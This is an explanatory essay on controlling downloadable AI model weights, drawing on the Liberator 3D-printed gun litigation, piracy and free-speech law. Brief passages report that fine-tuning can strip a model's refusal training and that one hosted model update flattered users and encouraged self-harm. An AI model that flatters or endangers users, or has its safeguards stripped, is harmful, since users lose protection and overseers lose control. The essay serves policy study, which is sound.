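# Controlling downloadable AI models: lessons from 3D-printed gun files, piracy and takedown law

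## Why copyable files are hard to control, and what model weights are

Model weights are the learned numbers that make an artificial intelligence (AI) model work, and they are stored in a computer file. When a developer publishes that file, anyone can download the model, run it on their own machine and change it, and anyone with a copy can pass it on. People can copy and share digital songs and films in the same way, as well as gun files, which are digital designs that a 3D printer or milling machine can turn into a firearm or a part of one. Record companies, film studios and governments have spent more than two decades trying to control those older files, and governments now face a similar problem with AI.

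Physical goods are rarely as hard to control as copyable files, because copying them in small numbers usually costs too much, and police and courts can stop large-scale copying. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, by Biddle, England and colleagues at Microsoft, drew this contrast in the early 2000s, when online file sharing was new. Its analysis rests on three assumptions: some fraction of users will obtain any widely distributed work in a form that permits copying; users will copy it if they can and if it interests them; and fast connections link those users. If all three hold, a lock on the file has to withstand every user, because a single unlocked copy can supply everyone else.

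The engineers left out secrets that only a few people hold, such as military and industrial ones. Model weights are a secret of this kind while the developer keeps them on its own servers, but become a mass-market file once it publishes them. Such secrets can be kept. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, lists no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025.

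### What the file contains and what it takes to run it

*Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, divides a model's life into two phases. In training, software running on specialised chips processes a body of data and produces the weights. In inference, other software combines the weights with the model's architecture, the structure that fixes how the weights interact, and computes an answer to whatever the user has typed. A person who opens the weights file sees only numbers. The file does nothing until a suitable machine processes it, just as a gun file does nothing without a printer.

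Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who downloads it pays none of that, but still has to pay for running the model, and that cost depends heavily on the model's size. The largest open models need substantial computing power and expertise to run or modify, which for now concentrates their misuse among well-resourced groups, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Smaller models run on ordinary computers. Quantisation lets a model fit on a smaller machine by storing each weight with fewer bits, at some loss of precision. Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that widely available tools now run quantised models on consumer hardware, where no cloud company can see how they are used.

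Anyone who has the weights can also change the model's behaviour through further training, called fine-tuning, which needs far less data and computing than the original training. People use it to adapt models to minority languages, legal drafting or medical note-taking. It can also undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests, and Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens those refusals by accident.

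An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and alter. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, on 27 July 2026 (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). Most developers of such models do not release their training data and code, though many people call the models "open source".

### Hosting a model and publishing it

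Most people use AI without touching the weights. They type into a website or app, or their software sends requests through a programming interface, and the developer's machines return the answers. This gives the developer controls that don't work on a downloaded copy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these as monitoring use, limiting the number of requests, spotting unusual activity, cutting off a customer, updating safeguards, investigating abuse and withdrawing the model.

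In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that it hosts. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users download more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) draw this comparison in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

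The loss of oversight is part of what attracts legitimate users, because a hospital or bank that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send confidential records to anyone. Publication doesn't hide all use, though. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes models running on a user's own computer from those on a rented general-purpose cloud or on a platform that specialises in hosting models. The specialised platforms know which models they serve, so a developer can arrange some monitoring with them. Some of the power to monitor and refuse use therefore passes to intermediaries, the businesses between publisher and user, such as hosts, internet providers, search engines and payment companies.

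A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back afterwards. Each download is a complete working copy that needs no further contact with its source. Even if the developer and the hosting site both delete their files, people who have downloaded the model can keep using it, post it elsewhere or exchange copies directly. Releasing a corrected version does not solve the problem either, because users can keep the old one.

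Even when a model's release can't be reversed, copies can be made harder to find. The *International AI Safety Report* judges that removing a model from the main hosting sites significantly hinders many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can still get it if somebody has stored or reposted it.

### Five control points

A control point is a stage between a file's creation and its harmful use at which a rule can apply. In *Internet Points of Control*, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2003) followed data through five phases: the source, the source's internet provider, the networks in the middle, the recipient's provider and the recipient. He argued that a measure's technical and policy strengths and weaknesses depend largely on which phase a government chooses. Model weights and gun files need a slightly different list, because they do harm only after a machine has processed them.

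| Control point | One tactic | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | A compulsory test or licence before release | The developer or designer |
| Host | Notice and takedown: the host removes material after a complaint and in return gains a shield from liability | The site that stores the file |
| Internet provider and search engine | Site blocking: an order that providers stop their customers from reaching a website | Companies that carry or direct traffic |
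| Machine that uses the file | A built-in check that refuses certain files | Makers of players, printers or chips |
| User | A lawsuit or prosecution | Rights holders, police and courts |

Of these, only the creator can act while every copy is still in one place. Rules for creators can be powerful, sometimes too powerful. Zittrain gives the example of a 1990s US law against sending indecent material to minors. The Supreme Court struck it down because publishers could not tell children from adults and would have withheld material that adults had a right to see. Rules for creators also work poorly against individuals who ignore the law until someone threatens them personally.

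Acting further along the path, at internet providers or inside users' machines, solves some of these problems and raises others. A Pennsylvania law, the main case in Zittrain's article, let the state's attorney general obtain court orders requiring internet providers to block residents' access to illegal pornography. Such an order can block material whose publisher is abroad, but does not remove it. Checks inside machines could in principle catch a file wherever it came from. Biddle and colleagues expected these checks to fail for music and films, partly because a player that refuses some files is worth less to its buyer than one that plays everything, and partly because owners of ordinary computers can replace the checking software. Gomes nevertheless favours such checks for AI and proposes chips that can attest to what they are running. The idea is more plausible for AI than it was for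 music because far fewer manufacturers make specialised AI chips than made music players, but millions of existing machines lack the feature.

### Friction, displacement and two kinds of user

Most measures at these points add friction, meaning cost, delay or difficulty that discourages people from getting a file without making it impossible. The political scientist Margaret Roberts developed the idea in her research on Chinese internet censorship. China blocks many foreign sites, but anyone with a virtual private network (VPN), a service that routes traffic around the block, can reach them. According to Stanford APARC's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*, an account of one of her talks, relatively few people bother. Most find the process too tiresome for what it offers, and fear of punishment explains little of their reluctance. Roberts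 told Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that internet users are mostly impatient, so a small change in how easily they can reach something has a big effect on what they read.

She distinguishes casual users, who give up when access becomes inconvenient, from determined users, who do not. People can move from one group to the other. VPN downloads jumped in 2015 as people looked for news after a chemical explosion in Tianjin. They had also risen in September 2014, after the government suddenly blocked Instagram during protests in Hong Kong. Many of the new VPN users wanted only their usual entertainment, but once past the block they went on to explore banned political sites.

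Displacement, the shift from a blocked source to another, can leave a government worse informed than before. Gomes fears this outcome for AI because restrictions on open-weight models might push users from auditable services towards informal channels and foreign providers. His evidence includes smuggled AI chips and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. This evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but not that the evasion cancelled out the benefit.

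How much friction helps depends on who causes the harm. If a film studio loses money because millions of people pirate its films instead of buying them, a measure that deters only casual users may recover much of the loss. If the feared harm is a single attack with a pathogen, the people deterred were probably never the danger. But a determined attacker with little skill may still fail at a technical obstacle. Some researchers are trying to create such obstacles by making weights resistant to tampering. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, and hope only to make the job sufficiently onerous.

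### Three outcomes to keep apart

A measure against a file can succeed in three senses, and success in one does not guarantee success in the next.

1. **The file became scarcer.** Fewer sites offer it, or searches turn it up less often.
2. **Use fell.** Fewer people watched the film, printed the gun or ran the model.
3. **Harm fell.** Sales recovered, or there were fewer shootings, frauds or attacks.

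Making a file scarcer may not reduce its use, because a popular file needs few sources to stay in circulation. Biddle and colleagues expected that small circles of friends could keep sharing the best-known songs and films even if every public index disappeared. If only casual users stop, use may fall with little effect on harm. Harm can also fall while the file remains widely available. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) treat it as a separate policy aim to reduce the damage caused by a given capability at a given level of spread. One way to do this would be to repair the software flaws that a model could help attackers exploit.

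Measuring the third outcome also requires a comparison with what would have happened anyway. In the AI debate, the usual term is marginal risk, meaning the risk that a model's release adds to that from existing models and other technologies. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse and found that most studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. Casper and colleagues note that researchers still struggle to track how open-weight models spread, who uses them and with what effect. Deleted pages are much easier to count, so it is tempting to measure scarcity instead of the other two outcomes.

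### Whether delay is worth having

Some people see model weights as the latest in a line of files that no government can contain. The fullest recent statement of this view is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, an essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. They argue that nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, while AI has no comparable physical bottleneck and its core techniques are well known. In their view, a government that wanted to stop a capability from spreading would have to restrict open-weight models, then hosted ones too, and its demands would grow as the technology advanced. They cite encryption software as a precedent. The US government put it under export controls and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations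 rolled back the restrictions, and online banking and commerce came to depend on the technology. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather put the effort into resilience, the capacity of hospitals, power grids and other systems to withstand attack.

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, agrees that permanent containment will fail, because matching any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper even as the best models get more expensive to build. An ability that first required a world-class computing cluster often needs only a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years. She draws a different lesson from this, that defenders can prepare in the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and that ability becoming widely available, since they know what is coming. She calls this interval an "adaptation buffer". She supports keeping the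 newest models private for months or years to lengthen it, but concedes that it may still prove too short.

The two positions overlap, since Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that tests before release could give defenders time. Others want firmer limits. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* would bar open release of the most capable systems but allow it for less capable ones. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models and so competes with open ones, opposes a ban on open-weight models but wants all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to undergo mandatory safety testing before release.

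Much of the remaining dispute is about how long the delay is and what defenders could do with it. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to twelve months, while Nobel and colleagues cite an average of about three months. A few months may be enough to repair a software flaw that a new model has exposed, but preparing defences against an engineered virus would take several years even in the best case, according to Anthropic.

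## The first printable pistol and the federal attempt to license its files, 2013 to 2021

In May 2013 the US State Department for the first time used its arms export rules against a file posted on the internet. It wanted to stop the spread of the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that people could make with a 3D printer. The design came from Defense Distributed, a Texas non-profit that law student Cody Wilson had founded to give everyone access to gun files. The resulting dispute lasted eight years and reached two federal appeals courts.

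### A hundred thousand copies in two days

After the school shooting at Sandy Hook in December 2012, the printer manufacturer MakerBot removed rifle parts from Thingiverse, its public library of designs, as Macpherson (2013) reported in *Blueprints for 3D handgun take refuge in Pirate Bay*. Designs banned from Thingiverse went to DEFCAD, a rival site run by Defense Distributed, according to Smithsonian Magazine. MakerBot's takedown therefore helped to supply a site whose gun files the government would soon want taken down.

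Wilson's group posted the Liberator's files in early May and counted about 100,000 downloads within two days. BBC's *Downloads for 3D-printed Liberator gun reach 100,000* reports that most were in the United States, followed by Spain, Brazil, Germany and the UK. The pistol was a poor weapon that fired one small-calibre bullet before it needed reloading and blew apart in a test with a larger rifle round.

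On 8 May the State Department wrote to Defense Distributed and told it to remove the files from public access while officials decided whether the files needed a licence. A violation could bring twenty years in prison and a fine of a million dollars. The group took the files down the next day, though Wilson said that removing them from public access altogether "might be an impossible standard".

### How posting a file came to count as an export

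The department's authority came from the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, which lets the president control exports of "defense articles". The State Department lists these articles on the Munitions List, which in 2013 included most ordinary firearms. The controls also covered "technical data" such as blueprints, plans and instructions. Under the regulations, disclosing technical data to a foreign person counted as an export, even if both people were in the United States.

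The Fifth Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016), the first appeals court ruling in the dispute, describes how the department applied these rules. The Liberator files were potentially technical data about a listed weapon, and posting them was an export because foreigners could download them. Defense Distributed therefore needed approval before posting them.

The rules exempted information in the public domain, such as material in bookshops and libraries, which seemed to prevent the department from requiring a licence for the files. The department answered that the exemption covered only what was already public, and that anyone who wanted to put technical data into the public domain had to ask first. On that reading, publishing the data in practice required an export licence.

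Beginning in 1978, the Justice Department repeatedly warned that the rules would violate the right to free speech if they required advance permission to publish unclassified information from private sources. In 1980 the State Department issued guidance that publication within the United States needed no approval. *The Right to Code and Share Arms* (Blackman 2020) recounts this history. Blackman was one of Defense Distributed's lawyers, so the article is partly advocacy, but the dissenting judge in the Fifth Circuit made much the same point. She also noted that the State Department had proposed in 2015 to add internet posting to its definition of an export but had not yet done so.

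Defense Distributed asked the department to rule on whether the regulations covered its files. The regulations allowed 45 days for an answer, but the department took nearly two years to decide that most of the files needed a licence.

### Why the Fifth Circuit left the restriction in place

Defense Distributed sued in May 2015 and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have suspended the licence requirement until the courts decided the case. The trial judge refused. In September 2016 the Fifth Circuit upheld the refusal by two votes to one, without deciding whether the files were protected speech or whether posting them was an export.

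The majority thought that wrongly granting the injunction would be worse than wrongly refusing it. If the court refused it and Defense Distributed later won, the group would have lost its rights temporarily. If the court granted it and the government later won, any files posted in the meantime "would remain online essentially forever", and the damage to national security would be permanent.

Defense Distributed objected that the Liberator was already on the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay. The majority replied that the group also wanted to post unreleased designs. These included files for milling the lower receiver of an AR-15 rifle, the part that US law treats as the firearm and that normally carries the serial number. The court kept the unreleased files offline because online copies are permanent, which had already made it pointless to chase the Liberator. The same reasoning would apply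 to model weights that a developer has not yet published.

The rule was narrower than the national security language suggested. The department controlled the files used to run the Ghost Gunner, a milling machine that Defense Distributed sold for making guns, but did not restrict exports of the machine itself. Americans could also lawfully use the files to make guns for themselves. Judge Edith Jones, dissenting, saw no immediate danger in a world already "awash with small arms". The majority answered that the ability to make untraceable guns with almost no technical skill was not yet widespread.

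The full Fifth Circuit voted nine to five against rehearing the case, and the Supreme Court declined to take it in January 2018. The licence requirement remained in force, but no appeals court had ruled it constitutional.

### The settlement and five days online

The government then gave way in a settlement signed on 29 June 2018. The State Department agreed to start removing the files from the Munitions List, to lift the controls temporarily in the meantime, and to send Defense Distributed a letter approving unlimited release. Blackman gives two reasons for the settlement. The department was already planning to transfer regulation of ordinary firearms to the Commerce Department, which did not require a licence for published technical data, and the Justice Department had advised that the government would probably lose on free speech grounds.

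The timing made the planned transfer harder to oppose, because public comment closed on 9 July and the settlement became public the next day, according to the *Order Granting in Part Plaintiff States’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2020). Three gun control groups asked the Texas court to step in, and on 27 July it refused. Wilson had his approval by 5 p.m. that day and began uploading ten files, five days before the date he had announced. All ten had been on the internet for years, and only one, the original Liberator, was in a printable form.

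Over the next few days, state attorneys general asked courts to block the release of the files, which were already online. Blackman writes that a Pennsylvania official did not know this until Blackman mentioned it. To avoid a wider order, Defense Distributed offered to block visitors from Pennsylvania and New Jersey. New Jersey then showed that mobile phones in the state could still reach the files, because phone companies route traffic through neighbouring states. Wilson's only solution was to block every mobile device.

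On 31 July a federal judge in Seattle, Robert Lasnik, granted a temporary order to a group of states led by Washington. He accepted that free speech was at stake but thought the risk of irreparable harm was too great. His order suspended the State Department's permission rather than telling Wilson to take down his site, but this made continued posting illegal, and Wilson shut the site that evening. Lasnik extended the order in August.

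In his final ruling, in November 2019, Lasnik cancelled both the temporary change and the letter because of how the government had reversed its position. As the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Litigation Highlight* (2019) explains, the State Department had not given Congress the required thirty days' notice. It had considered only whether keeping the files from foreigners would give the United States a military or intelligence advantage, though Congress had told it to consider world peace, national security and foreign policy. It also had not explained why files it had called a threat to national security no longer were one. The government could still have reached the same result by following the proper steps.

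### From the State Department to the Commerce Department

In January 2020 the government tried again, this time through full regulations. The State Department removed most ordinary firearms and their technical data from the Munitions List, and the Commerce Department took them over. Commerce's usual exemption for published material would have freed gun files from licensing altogether. After objections during the comment period, Commerce added an exception under which people would still need a licence to post online any file that can produce a firearm or its frame or receiver and is "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer or similar machine.

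Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia sued on the day the rules came out. They argued, as quoted by the gun control group Everytown, that the move "would effectively deregulate" the files. The wording of the exception does leave room for doubt, because a designer's file usually needs further processing before a printer can use it. Blackman's description of the 2018 upload suggests that nine of the ten files might have fallen outside a literal reading of the new rule. In March 2020 the Seattle court blocked the transfer of gun files, mainly because the public had no chance to comment on Commerce's late addition.

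The Ninth Circuit's *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021) overturned that order in April 2021, again by two votes to one. A 1989 amendment barred courts from reviewing the "designation" of items for the Munitions List, and the majority held that this covered removals as well as additions. A separate statute protected Commerce's decision from the kind of challenge the states had brought. The court did not decide whether the new rules were safe, wise or compatible with free speech. The dissenting judge thought Congress had meant to shield only additions from review. The injunction ended on 26 May 2021, according to the Federal Register (2021), and control of the files passed to Commerce.

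After eight years, the federal government still required a licence to post some gun files. The courts had repeatedly decided who could change the rule and by what procedure, but not whether the government could require a licence at all.

### What happened to the files

The Liberator had reached The Pirate Bay by the time Defense Distributed withdrew it, and was the most popular file in the site's 3D-printing category. The hosting service Mega deleted its copy, and its chief executive told the New Zealand news outlet NBR that the company would help identify downloaders if a court with jurisdiction required it to. But the Fifth Circuit found the files still on third-party sites in 2016, and Blackman wrote in 2020 that they remained readily available.

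Other designers meanwhile developed far more practical weapons than the Liberator. FOSSCAD, an online group that formed in 2013, collected and revised gun files. In 2020 another group, Deterrence Dispensed, released the FGC-9, a semi-automatic carbine that people could build without buying regulated gun parts. Fighters opposing Myanmar's military government later used it. Its main designer worked under a pseudonym in Germany, and the letter that stopped a named organisation in Texas from publishing its files could do little to stop such people. Their work also did more to improve what a printed gun could do than the Liberator's continued circulation did.

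### What the eight years delayed

The first of the three outcomes, scarcity, improved only slightly. The best-known source stayed closed except for five days in 2018, and at least one large host deleted its copy, but a user who knew the pistol's name could still find it. The restriction had more effect on files that Defense Distributed had not yet posted. The group published nothing new online between the 2013 letter and the Fifth Circuit's ruling more than three years later, and it complied again when the Seattle court intervened. The threat of prison can deter a publisher whom the government can identify and who intends to obey, but work on printable guns continued because other people could design them without Wilson's unreleased files.

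It is much harder to judge how many people used the file. Many of the first 100,000 people to download it may have wanted only to look at it or to make a political point. Those who meant to print it needed a 3D printer and, by Blackman's account, also had to work out the right settings. Nobody knows how many finished a pistol, or how many more would have if DEFCAD had stayed open.

The evidence on harm is even weaker. The government warned of assassinations, undetectable guns on aircraft and spare parts for terrorist groups, but these were predictions. The Fifth Circuit's majority weighed potential harm without giving any count of guns printed or crimes committed with them. Crime figures for home-made guns don't isolate printed ones, because they also include guns made from part-finished components. The case therefore gives no good reason to believe that the restriction reduced violence,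 though it may have.

### Did the ban advertise the gun?

The printable pistol was in demand before the State Department intervened in 2013. NPR's *After 100,000+ Downloads, Group With 3-D Gun Plans Goes Dark* (2013) had already published the download figure under an earlier headline when Defense Distributed's site closed. The group had promoted the pistol with a video and, according to International Business Times, had drawn 540,000 visitors in two days. Bans of this kind are often criticized for drawing attention to what they prohibit, and the State Department may have prolonged the story and made the file more attractive to people who dislike being told what they may read.

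The events of 2018 also count against the objection, because a surge of publicity did not produce a second rush of downloads on the scale of 2013. The lawsuits brought far more publicity than a routine upload would have, including a dozen television and radio interviews by Blackman in one day and a tweet from President Trump. Yet Blackman reports only "thousands" of downloads over the five days, compared with roughly 100,000 in two days in 2013. The comparison is rough, because Defense Distributed was blocking some visitors by then and many interested people must already have had copies.

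Defenders of the ban reply that an incomplete restriction can still be worthwhile. Fortune (2018) pointed out that governments rightly ban child sexual abuse material and malicious hacking even though they can't eliminate either. For gun files, the argument depends on deterring people by making the files harder to get. Closing the site named in news reports probably turned away some casual users, though no one measured how many went to The Pirate Bay instead. Those who gave up at that point were also unlikely to have bought a printer, learned to use it and assembled a working pistol, so deterring them may have prevented very few guns.

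## Whether a state may ban a file: New Jersey's gun-code law and the free speech question for weights

The eight-year dispute over the Liberator's files ended without a ruling on whether publishing them is speech. This matters because the First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. A legislature can usually ban sharing a file for any sensible reason if sharing it isn't speech, but if it is, the government has to justify the ban in court, often with evidence that the ban works.

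In February 2026 the Third Circuit, which hears federal appeals from New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, set out a test for when computer code counts as speech. Judge Krause's opinion in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) concerned a New Jersey law on gun files, but other courts could use the same test when deciding whether a government may ban the publication of model weights.

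### What the encryption cases decided

The argument that code is speech comes from the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department controlled encryption under the same munitions rules that it later applied to the Liberator. Bernstein sued after the department refused him permission to publish either the program or a paper describing it (Rozenshtein 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*).

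Software comes in two forms, and the difference mattered to the judges. Programmers write source code, which other programmers can read. A program then translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs.

In 1999 the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. It treated Snuffle's source code as speech because it had evidence that cryptographers used source code to state hypotheses precisely and check one another's work, much as mathematicians use equations. The licence requirement was therefore a prior restraint, a rule that requires official permission to speak, and US courts presume that such rules are unconstitutional. The judges expressed no view on whether object code is speech, because nobody had shown them how people use it to communicate, although Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, read the decision as holding that it is not.

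The opinion is not binding, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it when it agreed to have a larger panel rehear the case. The rehearing never took place. Rozenshtein writes that the State Department settled with Bernstein, but NRA-ILA (2026), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, reports that the government changed its rules and that the trial court then found nothing left to decide. Krause describes the rehearing as moot, which fits NRA-ILA's account better.

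By then the Commerce Department had taken over regulating encryption exports. In January 2000 it began letting people post encryption source code online without a licence, provided they told the government where to find it. The government thus gave up most of its control over published code before any appeals court had issued a final ruling striking down the rules.

A few months later, in *Junger v. Daley*, the Sixth Circuit went further than the Ninth had and held that the First Amendment protects source code in general. A professor wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. The court compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. What the code could do would matter only when judges asked whether the government had justified the restriction. For that question the court chose intermediate scrutiny,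 which requires the government to show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rule will reduce them directly and materially. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the regulations met that standard, although the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, presents *Junger* as a defeat for the government in its comments to a federal agency (CDT (2024)).

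A court can accept that code is speech and still uphold a ban on publishing it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about software that unlocked encrypted DVDs, the Second Circuit held that both source and object code can be speech when one programmer uses them to communicate with another. It still upheld the ban on posting the software because the law applied to the code's ability to decrypt a disc, regardless of what the code might also teach a programmer.

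### New Jersey's ban

In July 2018, as the federal government prepared to let Defense Distributed publish its gun files, New Jersey's attorney general told the company to stop offering them to the state's residents. The company took the files off its website and mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards for several months. That November the legislature made it a crime to give anyone in New Jersey, other than a registered or licensed gun manufacturer, digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a firearm, receiver, magazine or other component. The ban covers distribution "by any means", so it applies to memory cards as well as downloads.

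Unlike the federal licence requirement, New Jersey's law does not require publishers to get approval first, but they risk prosecution if they supply files to someone who is not allowed to receive them. Defense Distributed put its files back online in 2020 with a screening system that turns away New Jersey residents who lack a federal firearms licence. The law has therefore changed the company's behaviour, though residents can still look for the files elsewhere.

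Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, challenged the law. Courts in Texas and New Jersey then spent years disagreeing over which of them should hear the case. In 2023 the New Jersey trial judge dismissed the challenge because the complaint did not explain what made the files expressive. The judge told the plaintiffs what was missing and invited them to add it, but they appealed without amending the complaint.

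### How the Third Circuit's test works

Krause distinguished between speech that the First Amendment covers and speech that it protects. If the amendment covers an activity, a court must examine any restriction on it, and the activity is protected if the restriction fails that examination. The New Jersey case did not get past the question of whether the amendment applied.

The court agreed with the three earlier courts that the First Amendment can cover computer code. But it refused to presume coverage, because all code performs a function and some code is purely functional. The challenger therefore has to show that the particular use the law restricts involves expressing or communicating ideas. To decide this, a court looks at the code's technical form, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what, if anything, it communicates.

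Krause was rejecting *Junger*. She thought its comparison of code with a musical score failed because a score has no purely functional use, whereas code can make a machine carry out a task. She borrowed two examples from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Robbing a bank can teach someone how to rob one, and kicking people in the shins tells them what a kick is like, but neither is speech. If all code were protected speech, she reasoned, laws against spreading computer viruses would be in doubt. She also cited rulings that treat navigation charts as products, more like a compass than a book, even though they are full of information.

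The complaint had two defects. First, it listed many types of file without identifying which could program a printer. Some plainly fell outside the law, such as text files about federal gun statutes, and "files concerning" the Liberator might have contained only its history. Second, it asserted without supporting facts that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract". It even described the files as "mere information stores", which gave the judges little idea of what anyone used them to communicate.

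Headlines on both sides of the gun debate made the ruling sound broader than it was. AmmoLand's *Third Circuit Rules 3D-Printed Gun Files Are Not Protected Speech* (2026) reported a holding that the court did not make. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* also overstated the decision. Krause acknowledged that design files don't fit neatly into the categories of source and object code, and she left their status open. The court also did not decide whether New Jersey's law would survive if the First Amendment did cover the files. The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) itself attributes the dismissal largely to technicalities and perceived gaps in the record.

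A challenger who presents more facts might do better. Testimony about how hobbyists in groups such as FOSSCAD revise gun designs would resemble the evidence that helped Bernstein. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) argued that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of winning protection for their code, because it confirmed that code can be speech. But so far the test has mostly helped governments. California sued CTRLPEW, a Florida company whose website links to gun guides and design files, and the company responded by suing in a Florida federal court. Two weeks after the Third Circuit ruled, the Florida judge adopted its factors and refused CTRLPEW temporary relief, again for lack of facts. The company has since filed a *First Amended Complaint* (2026).

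### The petition to the Supreme Court

The Third Circuit refused on 10 April 2026 to rehear the New Jersey case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to hear it. Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) argues that the Third and Sixth Circuits now disagree about when a court should consider what code does. In the Sixth Circuit, under *Junger*, function affects how strong a justification the government needs, while under the Third Circuit's new test it can mean that the First Amendment does not apply.

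The courts do disagree, but the petition overstates how many are on the opposing side. It cites a 2022 appeals ruling from Washington, D.C., that code is speech, but concedes that nobody in that case disputed the point. *Junger* concerned source code, and the Third Circuit left open whether printable gun designs are enough like source code. The petition's first question is whether the case belonged in Texas all along, and a ruling on that question alone could undo the New Jersey judgment without settling anything about code.

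New Jersey at first declined to respond to the petition for Supreme Court review. The docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) shows that the Court requested a response in September and that the state filed its opposition on 25 November. By early December the Court had not announced whether it would hear the case.

### The case that weights are not speech

Most of the Third Circuit's factors favour a government that wants to restrict model weights, because people use weights mainly to make a machine compute answers. Rozenshtein made a similar argument two years before the ruling, in response to *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024), a letter from 23 organisations and two dozen academics. The letter warned that restrictions such as broad export controls on weights "may unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue", and cited *Bernstein*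 and *Junger*.

Rozenshtein replied that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, whereas weights serve mainly to tell a machine what to do. He gave the example of a toy model whose source code anyone who knows a little Python can follow, but whose weights even an expert cannot interpret by looking at them. He also considered whether weights might qualify as scientific data, since they are in a sense a compressed version of the training text. He thought they do not, because people use them mainly to run a model and rarely as a description of anything.

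He used another of Kerr's examples to answer the objection that experts can learn from weights. The best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand someone the lock and let them take it apart. Almost any object can convey information about itself in this way, so if that were enough, the First Amendment would cover almost everything.

Rozenshtein also wrote that later courts had avoided treating object code as speech. This supporting point is weaker, because *Corley* did treat object code as speech between programmers. The judges observed that a novel written entirely in ones and zeros would still be a novel. A file that people can't read unaided may therefore count as speech, so the argument against protecting weights has to rest on what people do with them.

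Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. The first concerns people's right to use a model, because a ban on weights might interfere with their own speech. Similarly, the government could not ban a video game just because the file on the disc is object code. He expects this exception to matter little in practice, because most people use models hosted by a company and never need the weights. The second is for someone who publishes weights as a protest, for example against AI regulation. The First Amendment would then apply, but the government could still win if it had an important aim unrelated to suppressing the message and restricted no more speech than necessary.

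The exception for users may be wider than he suggests. A hosted service works poorly for a hospital that has to keep records on its own machines, or for a researcher who needs to alter the model. Governments can also restrict hosted services. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes how the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to deny foreign nationals access to two of its hosted models, and the company responded by withdrawing them from everyone. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had represented Bernstein, objected that code is still speech, though it accepts that real cybersecurity risks may justify limited rules.

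### The case that they are

CDT, which helped to organise the 2024 letter, makes the opposing argument more fully in its own comments. It concedes that weights are not code and that nobody can read them directly. But it calls them "uniquely" expressive, because they reflect a vast body of human language and imagery and because users who run them receive words and pictures. On this view, the software that runs a model is a way of reading it. CDT adds that the First Amendment protects people who receive information as well as those who send it, so the argument does not depend on finding a human author for each answer.

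A ban on a video file would plainly raise a free speech question, even though nobody can watch the film by looking at the numbers in the file. The comparison with model weights is imperfect, because a film's makers decided what viewers would see, while a model's developer does not know what the model will write for a future user. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) would avoid the problem by separating a model's outputs, which people have an interest in receiving, from its weights, which the paper treats as operational parts. That separation is easy to maintain when a company hosts the model, but with an open-weight model, having the file lets the user obtain the output.

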